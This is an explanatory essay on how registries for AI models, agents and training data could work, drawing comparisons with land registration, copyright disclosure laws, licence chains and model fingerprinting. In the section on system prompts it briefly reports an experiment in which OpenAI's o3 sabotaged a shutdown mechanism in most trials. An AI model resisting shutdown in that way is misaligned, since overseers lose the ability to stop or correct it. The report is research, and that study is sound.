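A developer has to name each "large" public dataset, one that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as images. It also has to list the top 10% of the domain names its own crawlers copied, ranked by amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. For data licensed commercially from rightsholders, a developer only has to say that it has licences and what type of content they cover, because those rightsholders already know about the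 deal.

Hana could easily learn nothing from this. Suppose Kite used 200 million images from public datasets, including a set of one million bird photographs that contains the heron. That set is 0.5% of the total, so Kite can cover it with a general description. If Kite's crawler took the heron from Hana's own small website instead, the site would probably fall outside the top 10%. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders' questions about unlisted websites, but they don't have to.

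The EU's AI Office can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rule, but it will not check whether the developer used any particular work. The template also warns that people may still hold rights in a free public dataset. A summary, like an entry in the EU's database of high-risk systems, is therefore only an administrative record. It shows roughly where the data came from, and Hana could still quote it against Kite in court.

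Developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz searched for summaries in January 2026 and found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). They scored five documents from other developers against 242 criteria. In one of these, a "data summary" for Phi-4, Microsoft answered a question about the use of public data by stating that it follows the laws on personal information.

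Most of the big developers have since published something. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that two of the same researchers help run, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that seem to need one. Apertus, an open Swiss model, gets an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gets a C+ and a D+. The grades show how fully a developer answered the questions. Outsiders have a much harder time checking whether the answers are true, because few of them can see the data.

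In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the summary template asks for them. Most named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, without saying which version they used. The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

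California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI released since 2022. Developers must publish a summary on 12 topics, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted material. The law doesn't require a list of individual works. It has no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that the first disclosures, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were general.

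Elon Musk's company xAI has asked the courts to block the law, arguing that it forces developers to speak and to give away trade secrets. xAI says even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect. That worry is reasonable for an unusual dataset, but xAI's own disclosure names groups as broad as "public internet data", which would not help a rival or a photographer. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. An appeals court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November, so developers still have to publish their disclosures.

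### Opting out of text and data mining

In the EU, an opt-out can change what a developer is allowed to do. Under a 2019 directive, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) unless the rightsholder has reserved that right. The AI Act requires model developers to have a policy for respecting these reservations. Research organisations have a separate exception that rightsholders cannot opt out of.

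For works published online, the directive calls for a machine-readable opt-out. The usual method is a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a website that crawlers should leave alone. The file applies only to that website, so if a fan reposts the heron elsewhere, Hana's file does not cover the copy. A register of works could solve this by listing the picture itself, along with a digital fingerprint that developers can search for. The company Spawning built a register like this, which developers could check voluntarily. But the directive did not create an official register, and it does not specify whether an entry in a private one is enough to opt out.

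A false entry in an opt-out register does little harm, because a developer who respects it loses one picture, but a missing or unreadable entry can deprive a rightsholder of the right to object. The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a non-profit organisation that had downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website while building a dataset of image links and captions. The website's terms, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated copying. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION, partly because a prohibition written that way was not machine-readable in 2021, when LAION copied the picture.

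Developers use the EU template to state which opt-out methods they respected. Even if Kite truthfully answered that its crawlers obeyed robots.txt, Hana still would not know whether Kite had taken the heron from the fan's site.

### Copyright registration and disclosure bills

Copyright exists as soon as someone creates a work, whether or not they register it. In the United States, if Hana registers her heron photograph within five years of first publishing it, courts presume that her copyright is valid and that the facts on the certificate are true. This presumption is rebuttable because the Copyright Office examines the application but does not investigate who took the picture. To rebut it, Kite would have to produce evidence that someone else did.

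The owner of an American work must also normally register it before suing. Registration can affect who gets paid. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge ruled in 2025 that training on books was fair use, which needs no permission, but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement covered only books registered within certain time limits.

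The Copyright Office also records transfers of copyright, under a rule much like race-notice deed recording. Suppose Hana sells the copyright in the heron to one picture agency and then sells it again to another. The first agency wins if it records within a month of the sale, or two months if the parties signed abroad, or at any time before the second agency records. Otherwise the second agency wins, provided that it recorded first, paid, and acted in good faith without notice of the earlier sale. As with land, recording does not give a buyer ownership if the seller never owned the copyright.

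None of this would show what Kite used. In 2024 Adam Schiff, then a congressman, introduced a bill to make developers send the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data at least 30 days before releasing a model. The Office would have published these notices in an online database. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In February 2026 Schiff, by then a senator, and Senator John Curtis introduced a similar bill, the CLEAR Act.

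Under the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, a copyright owner who believed in good faith that a developer had used their work could subpoena the developer's training records. If the developer did not comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work. This would help Hana more than a summary would, because it would move the burden of proof to the company that has the records. Either bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

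| Record | What it concerns | Legal effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU summary | Broad origin of the data | Administrative record, with fines for breaking the rule |
| California disclosure | Broad origin of the data | Administrative record, with no penalty of its own |
| Machine-readable opt-out in the EU | Permission | Ends the general permission to mine the work |
| US copyright registration | Ownership | Rebuttable evidence, if the owner registers in time |
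| Recorded US copyright transfer | Ownership | Notice and priority |

### What happens to licences

Most developers who use public datasets rely on the licence label on the download page, which is less formal than any of these. Creative Commons and other standard licences let an owner give everybody permission at once, often with conditions. A "permissive" licence such as MIT or Apache-2.0 allows almost any use if people keep the licence text and the owner's name. A "share-alike" licence requires anyone who shares an adapted version of the work to do so under the same terms.

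In the first large audit of these labels, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Shayne Longpre and colleagues traced 1,858 text datasets back towards their creators. Popular hosting sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. The sites often described a dataset as freer to use than its creator had intended.

In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) at Queen's University in Canada later followed licences further, from datasets on the website Hugging Face to the models trained on them and then to applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They found that a permissive licence replaced more restrictive terms in 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application. Only 3.9% of share-alike datasets led to a model with a share-alike licence.

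Even a permissive label may not establish that a user has permission to reuse the data. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) checked 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models with permissive labels. Only 2.3% of the datasets and 3.2% of the models included both the full licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 74.2% of the applications. They argue that reuse without these documents may fall outside the licence. A court might well be more forgiving towards a user whom the real owner had invited to copy the data. But without a copyright notice, the user often can't tell whether the person who chose the label was the owner.

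The team's latest study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 chains, each made up of one dataset, one model and one application. In 62.3% of them, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where the dataset had none, the model had one in 88.8% of cases. Among the chains with a licence at every step, 37.5% lost at least one type of licence along the way. Share-alike terms reached the application in 739 of 15,678 cases (4.7%), while permissive licences did so in 95.1%.

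These percentages count chains, so a popular model can affect them greatly. One small language model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has 21 declared training datasets and appears in 1,656 applications, which could produce up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. The model is labelled Apache-2.0, although nine of its datasets have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. The sample also leaves out most models on Hugging Face, because only 7.1% have declared training data.

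A changed label isn't always a breach either. An application's licence normally covers the application's own code. If that code downloads a model when it runs, the model's terms still apply, whatever the application's label. It is also unsettled whether a model counts as an adaptation of its training data, which would trigger a share-alike condition. The 95.1% survival rate is weak evidence of how carefully people treat permissive licences, since about nine in ten of the application licences in the team's 2025 audit were permissive anyway.

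The studies are much better evidence about what a label proves. An "Apache-2.0" label on a model's page does not prove that the owners of the training data agreed to anything.

### How one false licence spreads

Hana posts a photograph of a heron on her website, marked "all rights reserved". Ivo writes a program that collects a million bird photographs from the web, including Hana's, and uploads them to Hugging Face as a dataset called Birds. He labels the dataset MIT-licensed. He may have been thinking of his program and the captions he wrote, which he can license, but the label is false for Hana's photograph because he has no right to license it.

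Jade downloads Birds, deletes the blurred and duplicate pictures, shrinks the rest and removes the web addresses to save space. She publishes the result as Birds Clean, names Birds as the source and keeps the MIT label. Kite trains its image generator on Birds Clean, names the dataset in the model's documentation and releases the model under Apache-2.0. Lena builds a greeting card app with the model. Her lawyer checks all three records and finds a permissive licence on each.

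Jade's and Kite's records accurately show that Jade got the pictures from Ivo and Kite got them from Jade, each time with an MIT label. The lawyer could compare the records without finding a contradiction, just as a title searcher can find a series of genuine deeds that all depend on an earlier forgery. To check Ivo's label, the lawyer would have to compare it with Hana's website, but Jade has deleted the address.

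Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated labelled as MIT-licensed, although the books' authors and publishers had not given permission. Developers trained models on it and released them under their own licences. A Danish rights organisation forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, but this did not change the models already trained on it.

In the heron example, the false licence may harm Jade more than Kite. Jade is publishing copies of Hana's picture, and her good faith does not give her permission. Kite may not need Ivo's licence at all if its training counts as fair use in the United States or falls within the European mining exception. American courts have reached different conclusions on fair use, depending on the facts. A buyer of land with a forged deed in the chain has no comparable fallback. But *Bartz* shows that a developer can win on training and still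 pay heavily for how it got the data, so developers need a reliable record of where their data came from.

### Hashes and content credentials

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single pixel changes the hash. If Kite publishes a hash of its training data today, an auditor can check years later whether the files Kite hands over are the same ones. The hash doesn't show that Kite trained the model on those files, or that it used no others.

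Content credentials are signed records that travel with a picture, video or sound file, under a standard from an industry group called C2PA. A credential might state which camera took the heron picture, when, and how Hana edited it. It also includes a hash of the picture and a digital signature made with a private key. Anyone can check whether the picture has changed since it was signed and whose certificate the signer used, but they can't tell from the signature whether the signer's statements were true.

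Suppose a thief copies Hana's heron photograph, removes her credential and signs a new one that names the thief as the photographer. Both signatures are valid. A trustworthy timestamp could show that Hana had the picture first, which would be useful evidence, but the first person to sign a picture did not necessarily take it. Even a credential that correctly names Hana does not show whether she has sold the copyright or who has her permission to use the picture.

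Credentials are also easy to lose. When Jade's program shrinks the heron picture and saves it as a new file, the hash changes and the credential may disappear. Watermarks and fingerprints that tolerate small changes can sometimes reconnect a picture with its credential, but only if someone checks them.

Ivo could sign Birds as well, including its MIT label. His signature would prove that he chose the label and that nobody had altered it since, which would give Hana someone to sue. Blycha and colleagues would go further and register datasets in the same way as agents, so Kite could find out who was responsible for Birds before training on it. But Ivo could still register the same false licence unless the registry asked how he got permission for the pictures.

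## What exactly would be registered, and where does the comparison with land fail?

A land register works because a plot of land stays where it is. England's general boundaries rule leaves the exact edges of Olive's plot uncertain, but nobody mistakes her house for one in the next street, and the title number will still refer to the same ground in a century.

Some registers cover things that have no fixed location. BTW Media, a trade publication, compares land registries with the bodies that register blocks of internet addresses. A company can use one block from several countries at once, but the block is a range of numbers with exact limits. An AI model has no fixed location either, and it isn't obvious what separates one model from another.

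### Weights, versions, prompts and tools

The weights are the obvious equivalent of a plot, because anyone who has them can run the model. But developers often change the weights and keep the product's name, so an entry needs a version as well as a name, and somebody has to decide how big a change makes a new version. Names also aren't unique. A California software company that says it used the name Astra first has sued OpenAI for trademark infringement, according to Law360's *OpenAI's 'Astra' Name Causes 'Reverse Confusion,' Co. Says*.

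The system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives a model, can change what the model does without changing its weights. Small differences in wording can matter. Arbel and colleagues describe an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial trials. It resisted less when the researchers changed "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down".

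A model's performance also depends on the tools around it. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of computer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0 in Anthropic's Claude Code program and 65.4 in an optimised setup, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026).

The right unit to register depends on what the searcher wants to know. Someone asking where a model came from needs an entry for its weights. Someone asking whether the model will behave as it did in a safety test needs a single entry covering the weights, prompt and tools, and that entry goes out of date whenever the company rewords the prompt.

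### Hashes and fingerprints

If Alder registers a hash of its weights file, a customer can check that a download is identical to the registered file. Kite could do the same for its training data. But the hash changes if anyone edits even one weight out of a trillion, or compresses the model by storing each weight less precisely to save memory. A thief could therefore make an edit that no user would notice, and the stolen copy would no longer match the registered hash.

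Researchers have therefore looked for fingerprints, patterns in a model that survive editing. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) gave 32 models the same 250 prompts and compared the 20 likeliest next tokens from each. Their score is the number of tokens two lists share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both, so two lists with 10 tokens in common score 10/30, or 0.33. Models compressed to 8 bits per weight scored 0.92 against their originals. At 4 bits the score was 0.82 to 0.85, barely above the 0.81 for the most similar pair of different models.

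The method was worse at finding a model's parent, the model its developer started from. For five models with known parents, the true parent came first among 33 candidates once and second four times. Pairs of models trained separately on identical data scored 0.48 on average, higher than the 0.39 for models and their parents. That comparison covers only three pairs of each kind, and the gap nearly disappears after a correction for shared vocabulary. Even so, a high score could mean that two developers used the same data, not that one copied the other's model.

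*Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) tests whether two models are related by looking for shared mistakes. The method gives the suspect model 40 multiple-choice questions on which the original model reliably picks a wrong answer that an unrelated model seldom picks. In one example, a related model gave the original's answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and an unrelated model did so on 10. Across 770 pairs, the method detected 87.8% of related pairs at a setting that wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated ones. The best of four older methods detected 19.4%, but much of that gap came from differences in prompt format. When every model received its questions in the same raw format, *Stemma* detected 89.8% and the best older method 81.6%.

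A 1% error rate is too high for a registry to rely on the scores alone. If it compared one new model with 5,000 unrelated registered models, it could expect about 50 false matches. Zhang and colleagues warn against using the scores as the only basis for attribution, and they did not test the method on models that developers had deliberately disguised.

The original developer's records can provide much stronger statistical evidence. Suppose Alder trained its model on documents in random order. Models tend to remember later documents better, and some of this pattern survives fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a suspect model predicts Alder's later documents better than the earlier ones. An unrelated model should show no such pattern,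 because the order was random. In all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models, the pattern was so strong that an unrelated model would show it by chance at most about once in 100 million times. A registry could use this test only if developers kept their training order and were willing to share it.

According to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), most other methods have no such guarantee because they use rules of thumb to set the threshold for similarity. The method in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) is an exception. It calculates exact probabilities in some cases but needs both models' weights.

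Heavy editing of a model can defeat its fingerprint. In *Fingerprints Run in the Family*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) traced image generators from sets of their pictures. They linked lightly changed models and some blends of two models to the right family in 551 of 576 sets. For models retrained for a distinct style, such as anime, they succeeded in only 1 of 360 sets. Replacing the decoder alone, the part that turns a model's internal numbers into a picture, made all 24 sets from one generator look like another's. They recommend that a registry hold a fingerprint for each base model at each image resolution and record the model's decoder.

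Developers can also plant a fingerprint in a model, but blending the model with another weakens it. In *FPEdit* (2025), a planted fingerprint worked at least 99% of the time when a second model made up 20% of the blend, but only 58% of the time when it made up 30%.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers, copies no weights. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) reported allegations that two Chinese companies had distilled an OpenAI model. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a separate test for distillation, but the investigator needs questions similar to the ones the copier used.

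### Cursor and Upstage

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without saying that it had started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to VentureBeat, a developer found out within hours by intercepting Cursor's network traffic and seeing a model name containing "kimi-k2p5". The developer did not use a fingerprint. Cursor confirmed the connection, and its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi as the base model.

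Moonshot said that Cursor had used Kimi through an authorised commercial partnership with a hosting company. Cursor may still have broken the licence by not crediting Kimi at first. A fingerprint test could have shown that Composer 2 came from Kimi, but not whether Cursor had permission.

It is also unclear how a registry should have recorded Composer 2. Cursor said that about a quarter of the computation behind it went into Kimi and the rest into Cursor's own training. If Olive extends her house to four times its size, it still stands on the same plot. Models have no equivalent of the plot to settle whether Composer 2 is a version of Kimi or a new model. A registry could avoid the question by giving each model its own entry and linking the two.

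Accusations can be wrong too. On 1 January 2026 Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean company Sionic AI, claimed that a rival, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B model from a Chinese one. Ko had found a 96.8% similarity in some of the parameters. The claim was serious because Upstage was competing in a government programme for models that Korean teams had trained from scratch.

The next day Upstage presented its training records at a public meeting, which it broadcast live. Its chief executive argued that those parameters would look similar in any large language model. Ko apologised on 3 January and admitted publishing the claim before cross-checking it, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The ministry still put the model through another round of verification, KoreaTechDesk reported. Upstage defended itself by producing the model's training history,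 much as a landowner under deed recording defends a title by producing its history.

### Which agent did it?

Agents are even harder to identify than models. Hadfield and colleagues want an identifier that can track an agent when it splits into different versions, makes identical copies of itself or merges with another agent, whether the agent lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years.

When landowners split or merge plots, the pieces always add up to the whole. If Olive sells half her garden, she has half left, but if Finch's purchasing agent copies itself, there are two complete agents. Unless Finch has planned for this, each may act as if it can spend £5,000.

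Suppose Finch is responsible for an AI agent that has been copied, and one of the two copies orders coffee from a wholesaler. Thin identity is the link between an agent and a responsible person. Both copies are still linked to Finch, so the wholesaler knows whom to bill. Thick identity is harder to establish because it requires identifying the agent that acted, which may be one program or a whole group of programs that pursue the same goals.

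Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why thick identity matters. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty. But if both twins are content as long as one of them prospers, Anna may confess to what Betty did and give her own money to Betty before a court can take it. The law then has to treat the twins as one agent and punish both.

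Applying this to AI requires knowing which programs share goals, which is very difficult. Copies of one model may cooperate or compete, and models from different companies may work together. An agent's weights, prompt and memory may change one at a time until nothing of the original is left. Two agents can behave alike while pursuing different goals, and researchers cannot reliably determine an agent's goals from its weights.

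Thin identity is a more realistic aim for a registry. It can check that Finch exists and agreed to answer for an agent, but it has no good way to check an entry about the agent's goals. Arbel and colleagues object that owners often cannot foresee what their agents will do. They point out that if a shop employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee and not just the shop. That is a good reason to look for ways of penalising agents directly, and their A-corp is one attempt, but the need for such penalties doesn't make goals any easier to register.

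### Instance, deployment or responsible person

Suppose Finch's agent starts a new copy for every order, and the cafés place 50 orders a day. Registering each instance, or running copy, would create 18,250 entries a year. The wholesaler could tell which copy had sent an order, but nearly all the entries would be for copies that were no longer running.

Registering each deployment would create one entry for the purchasing agent as Finch has set it up, including its model, prompt, tools and spending limit. All copies of the agent would share that entry. The registry could suspend this agent without affecting Finch's others, but if one copy went wrong, the registry would need Finch's own logs to identify it.

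Registering only the responsible person would need the fewest entries and changes. The wholesaler could look up Finch's address, as it already can in a company register, but could not check whether an agent that claimed to act for Finch really did.

For ordinary purchases, it is probably best to register the deployment, link it to a responsible person and require that person to keep logs of the instances. Identifying each instance may be worthwhile for riskier acts. Hadfield and colleagues suggest stricter identification for opening bank accounts, renting AI chips and synthesising biological materials.

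### Where the comparison fails

Land law has to choose between Olive and Bea because only one household can have Olive's house. Alder and Birch can both run the model they built together, so their dispute is about who may sell it and who may stop others from using it. Priority rules would still help if Alder had promised each of two customers an exclusive licence, but most users of a model do not need exclusive access.

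Protecting occupiers who are not on the land register is partly justified because a buyer can visit a house and see who lives there. Inspecting a model's weights does not show who else has a copy, so a rule that protected unregistered users of a model would bind buyers to claims they could not discover.

Unlike land, model weights can move from one country's legal system to another. An American company, for example, built Composer 2 from a Chinese company's weights. China has embraced open-weight models, which can lack oversight, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A court can order the sale of a house in its own country regardless of who owns it. An AI registry could pressure only the developers, hosting companies and customers within its reach, so its entries would have little effect abroad unless other countries agreed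 to recognise them.

A house can last for generations, so its owners have time to recover the cost of a careful first registration. A model may be valuable for only months or weeks. Cursor has already followed Composer 2 with Composer 2.5, also built from Kimi's weights, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. If a registry investigated each model's origins as thoroughly as it would a first land title, the developer might release a newer model before the investigation ended. Most checks would have to be automatic, with a full investigation only when someone disputes an entry.

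Landowners usually want to be on the register because registration protects their property. Most proposed AI registers would give the registered person duties, such as reporting tests or being liable for an agent's debts. An English buyer who fails to register loses legal ownership, but a model works the same whether or not it is registered. AI registers are therefore likely to have more missing entries than land registers, except where registration brings a benefit such as limited liability.

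Finally, a land registry can often repair a mistake by putting the true owner's name back. Suppose an AI registry wrongly lists a thief as the owner of Alder's secret model, and a hosting company relies on the entry and publishes the weights. Correcting the entry will not retrieve the copies people have already downloaded. Alder can only be compensated with money, and its loss is harder to value than a house. Checking an entry before anyone relies on it is therefore more important for AI models than for land.

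### What carries over

As with land, two people can claim the same exclusive licence or the same name, such as Astra. Strangers also have to rely on the register, because the coffee wholesaler cannot investigate Finch's software before every delivery, just as Bea cannot read a century of deeds.

Forged authority is almost the same problem in land and AI registries. Frank signs as Olive, just as a fraudster registers a key as "Finch Purchasing". In each case an official can see that the form is complete but may not know who sent it. Entries in either registry can also become outdated. In San Francisco Solano, more than a quarter of the plots no longer belonged to the person on the register, and an agent's entry could just as easily name a company that has since sold the agent or cancelled its authority.

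BTW Media suggests that a registry should state exactly what it verified for each change in its register. For instance, it may have verified that a request came from an authorised account, but not that the company's directors had agreed to a sale. Likewise, a registry could record that Cursor named Kimi as the base model for Composer 2 and that Moonshot confirmed the partnership, without deciding whether Composer 2 was a new model.

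## What should an entry in an AI register prove, and who should pay when it is wrong?

An entry in an AI register should settle only some facts. To decide which, it helps to ask whether the registry can check a fact cheaply, who relies on it, and who can best prevent a mistake. Land registries already do this. In England, an entry settles who owns a house but usually not its exact boundary, because surveying every plot would cost too much.

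### Six facts

Identity is the easiest fact to check. When Finch registers its purchasing agent, the registry can send the agent a random number to sign, which shows that the agent holds the private key. Suppliers can check later messages in much the same way. Arbel and colleagues compare this to the certificates that browsers use billions of times a day to confirm they have reached the right website. Only Finch can keep its key secret, so a message signed with that key should count as Finch's until Finch reports the key stolen. After that, the registry is responsible for publishing the warning promptly.

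Checking the name of the responsible person takes more work. The registry can look Finch up in the company register for almost nothing, but this shows only that Finch exists. To find out whether Finch agreed to answer for the agent, the registry has to contact Finch at an address the applicant did not supply.

Finch decides the scope of the agent's authority, so the registry doesn't have to judge whether a £5,000 limit is sensible. Finch should have to honour the limit it published, because suppliers cannot see what its managers said in private. A supplier who accepts a larger order should not be able to rely on the entry. But a limit on each order does not limit the total. If ten suppliers each accepted a £5,000 order in the same minute, Finch would owe £50,000. Finch could publish a daily limit on the total instead, but the registry would then have to keep a running balance, as a bank does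 for a payment card.

The registry records when each filing arrives, so the filing time should be conclusive, and the registry should pay if it gets the time wrong. If Alder promises two customers the same exclusive licence, the filing time can decide whose claim ranks first, but it does not prove that Alder had the right to grant the licence.

Safety is much harder to prove because, according to Hadfield, there is no established science for evaluating the risks of a particular AI system. A drug company knows which risks to look for and how to run a trial, while testers of AI models largely improvise. An outsider who tests a model through its developer's online service may not know whether the developer changed it afterwards. The entry should therefore record who tested which version, when, and with what result, without listing the model as safe.

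The testers' reliability is also a problem. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 500 British firms sell AI assurance, and reports that few if any are accredited by the national accreditation service. These firms also stand to lose little compared with the risks they assess. Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed that governments license private regulators. For example, a government might require self-driving cars to have fewer accidents than human drivers, and competing licensed firms would work out what carmakers had to do. An entry could then name the licensed firm that approved a system, which would be more useful than a developer's own word but would still be one firm's judgement.

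Rights in data are also too expensive to check. The registry cannot ask a million photographers whether Ivo had permission to use their pictures. If he states that he did and is wrong, he should be liable to Jade and Kite, who relied on him, but his statement should not affect Hana's copyright.

None of the AI proposals assigns legal effects in quite this way. The effects in the last column are inferences from the evidence on land registers and AI systems.

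| Fact | Can the registry check it cheaply? | Who relies on it? | Who can best prevent an error? | Suggested effect (inference) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Yes | Counterparties | The holder of the key | Conclusive against the holder until it reports the key stolen |
| Responsible person | Fairly cheaply, by contacting the person named | Counterparties, accident victims, courts | The registry | Binds a person who agreed to the entry, and nobody else |
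| Scope of authority | It only needs to confirm who set the limit | Counterparties | The responsible person | Binds the responsible person up to the published limit |
| Time of filing | Yes | Rival claimants | The registry | Conclusive |
| Safety | No | Customers and the public | The developer and its testers | A record of tests, with no certificate |
| Rights in data | No | Developers and their customers | Whoever assembled the dataset | Binds only the person who made the statement |

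### Whom should an entry bind?

The rule for the responsible person is the most contestable. If Finch registered the agent, it should not be able to deny responsibility to a wholesaler who relied on the entry. Common-law courts apply a similar principle, estoppel, which can stop people from going back on a statement after someone else has reasonably acted on it. Finch chose to make the statement, gains from being believed, and can correct the entry at any time. None of this is true if someone else used Finch's name without permission.

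Some cases fall in between. Suppose Finch gives a contractor its registry password to set up one agent, and the contractor secretly registers a second. Finch did not agree to the second agent but made it possible, much as the Breskvars did when they handed over a signed transfer with the buyer's name left blank. It seems fair to bind Finch. If a criminal instead broke into Finch's well-protected computers and stole the password, Finch would look more like Olive. A disadvantage of a rule based on consent is that a court would have to decide which kind of case it had, and the legal dispute might cost more than the goods.

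The registry could avoid some of these disputes by emailing Finch and treating silence as agreement, but many people don't watch for such messages. Relatively few English landowners have signed up for HM Land Registry's free alerts. Keeping the entry inactive until Finch replies would be safer.

The rule also helps only people who relied on the entry, and a pedestrian hit by Finch's delivery robot never looked at the register. For the pedestrian, the entry should be evidence that Finch is responsible for the robot unless Finch proves otherwise, like the presumption about who keeps a British car. A wholesaler who knew that an entry was false should get no protection.

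### The impostor's coffee machines

Suppose an impostor registers an agent in Finch's name. The agent orders £50,000 of coffee machines on credit and has them sent to a rented warehouse. The wholesaler checks the register, finds Finch's name and ships the machines. The impostor has disappeared with the machines by the time Finch receives the bill.

If the entry is conclusive, Finch owes £50,000 for machines it never ordered. The wholesaler has no reason to wonder about the warehouse, but Finch has to watch the register for misuse of its name. So does every other company, including those that have never used an AI agent. Impostors would probably pick companies with good credit.

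Land law in some places accepts a similar result because Olive and Bea cannot both have the house. Here the loss is only money, so if somebody is going to compensate for it, paying the wholesaler directly is simpler than charging Finch and then reimbursing Finch.

If the entry is void, the wholesaler bears the loss and has good reason to telephone Finch before shipping. Suppose each call takes £10 of staff time and always exposes an impostor. Calling is worthwhile if more than one in 5,000 orders of this size is fraudulent. For a £500 order, the break-even rate is one in 50. The wholesaler would probably ship small orders without calling, or refuse agents it did not know.

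A rule that protects only later relying parties would usually leave the loss with the wholesaler too, because the wholesaler dealt directly with the impostor's agent. But suppose the wholesaler sells Finch's unpaid invoice to a finance company for £48,000. The finance company is a later party, so Finch would have to pay it £50,000. The wholesaler would lose only £2,000 and would have much less reason to call Finch in the first place, unless Finch could recover the money from it. Such a rule suits land because a house may have many later buyers, but most orders end with a delivery, so there will often be no later party to protect.

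Under a better rule, the entry would not bind Finch, but the registry would have to pay the wholesaler if it had wrongly marked Finch's consent as confirmed. The registry would then have a reason to check, and it would only have to check each company once. If confirming Finch costs £20 and 20 suppliers would otherwise each spend £10 on a call, the register saves £180. The wholesaler could still bear the first 10% of the loss, or £5,000, so that it has a reason to ask about a strange delivery address.

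| Rule | Who loses the £50,000? | Who has a reason to check? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conclusive entry | Finch | Finch, by watching the register |
| Void entry | The wholesaler | The wholesaler |
| Protection for later parties only | The wholesaler, or mostly Finch if the wholesaler sells the invoice | The wholesaler, unless it can sell the invoice and keep the money |
| Registry guarantees Finch's consent | The registry, £45,000; the wholesaler, £5,000 | Mainly the registry |

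### Fast reliance and false assurance

The best argument for strong entries is speed. Arbel and colleagues describe how a bank that lends to a small company checks the state's register and then contacts the company's managers to confirm their authority, which can involve notarised documents, board resolutions and days of correspondence. An agent has no manager to telephone, but a supplier's software could check its signature and spending limit in perhaps 100 to 300 milliseconds. If the supplier still had to ring Finch, the register would save little time.

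If businesses are penalised for failing to check an agent's credentials, as Arbel and colleagues propose, it would also be unfair to give them no protection when they do check. Blycha and colleagues point out that national digital identity schemes typically already let people rely on an accredited credential and include rules on liability or redress when something goes wrong.

The first argument for weak entries is that strong ones can give false assurance. A supplier that sees "registered" next to Finch's name may stop noticing warning signs, just as Swift lent money on Mrs Rani's house without asking her a simple question that would have exposed the fraud. An official logo on a medical chatbot could make its users less careful in the same way.

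Strong entries also give companies more reason to influence the registry. If an entry certified safety, large developers would press for tests that their own models could pass and smaller rivals could not afford. According to Hadfield, AI companies and industry-led standards bodies already decide how much risk is acceptable, with little government oversight. Blycha and colleagues propose a registry that is independent of everyone who develops or uses AI agents and that answers to a court or regulator. That should help, although the registry may still depend on large developers for technical advice.

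Finally, a strong entry can impose liability on someone who never agreed to it, as a conclusive entry does to Finch.

These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly concern different facts. A wholesaler with half a second to accept an order needs to know who will pay and up to what amount, but doesn't need a certificate that the agent's model is safe. An entry can therefore be definite about payment and cautious about safety. Liability without consent is the exception, because it concerns the same fact that suppliers most want to rely on, so the registry, and not Finch, should guarantee that fact.

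### What would a compensation fund need?

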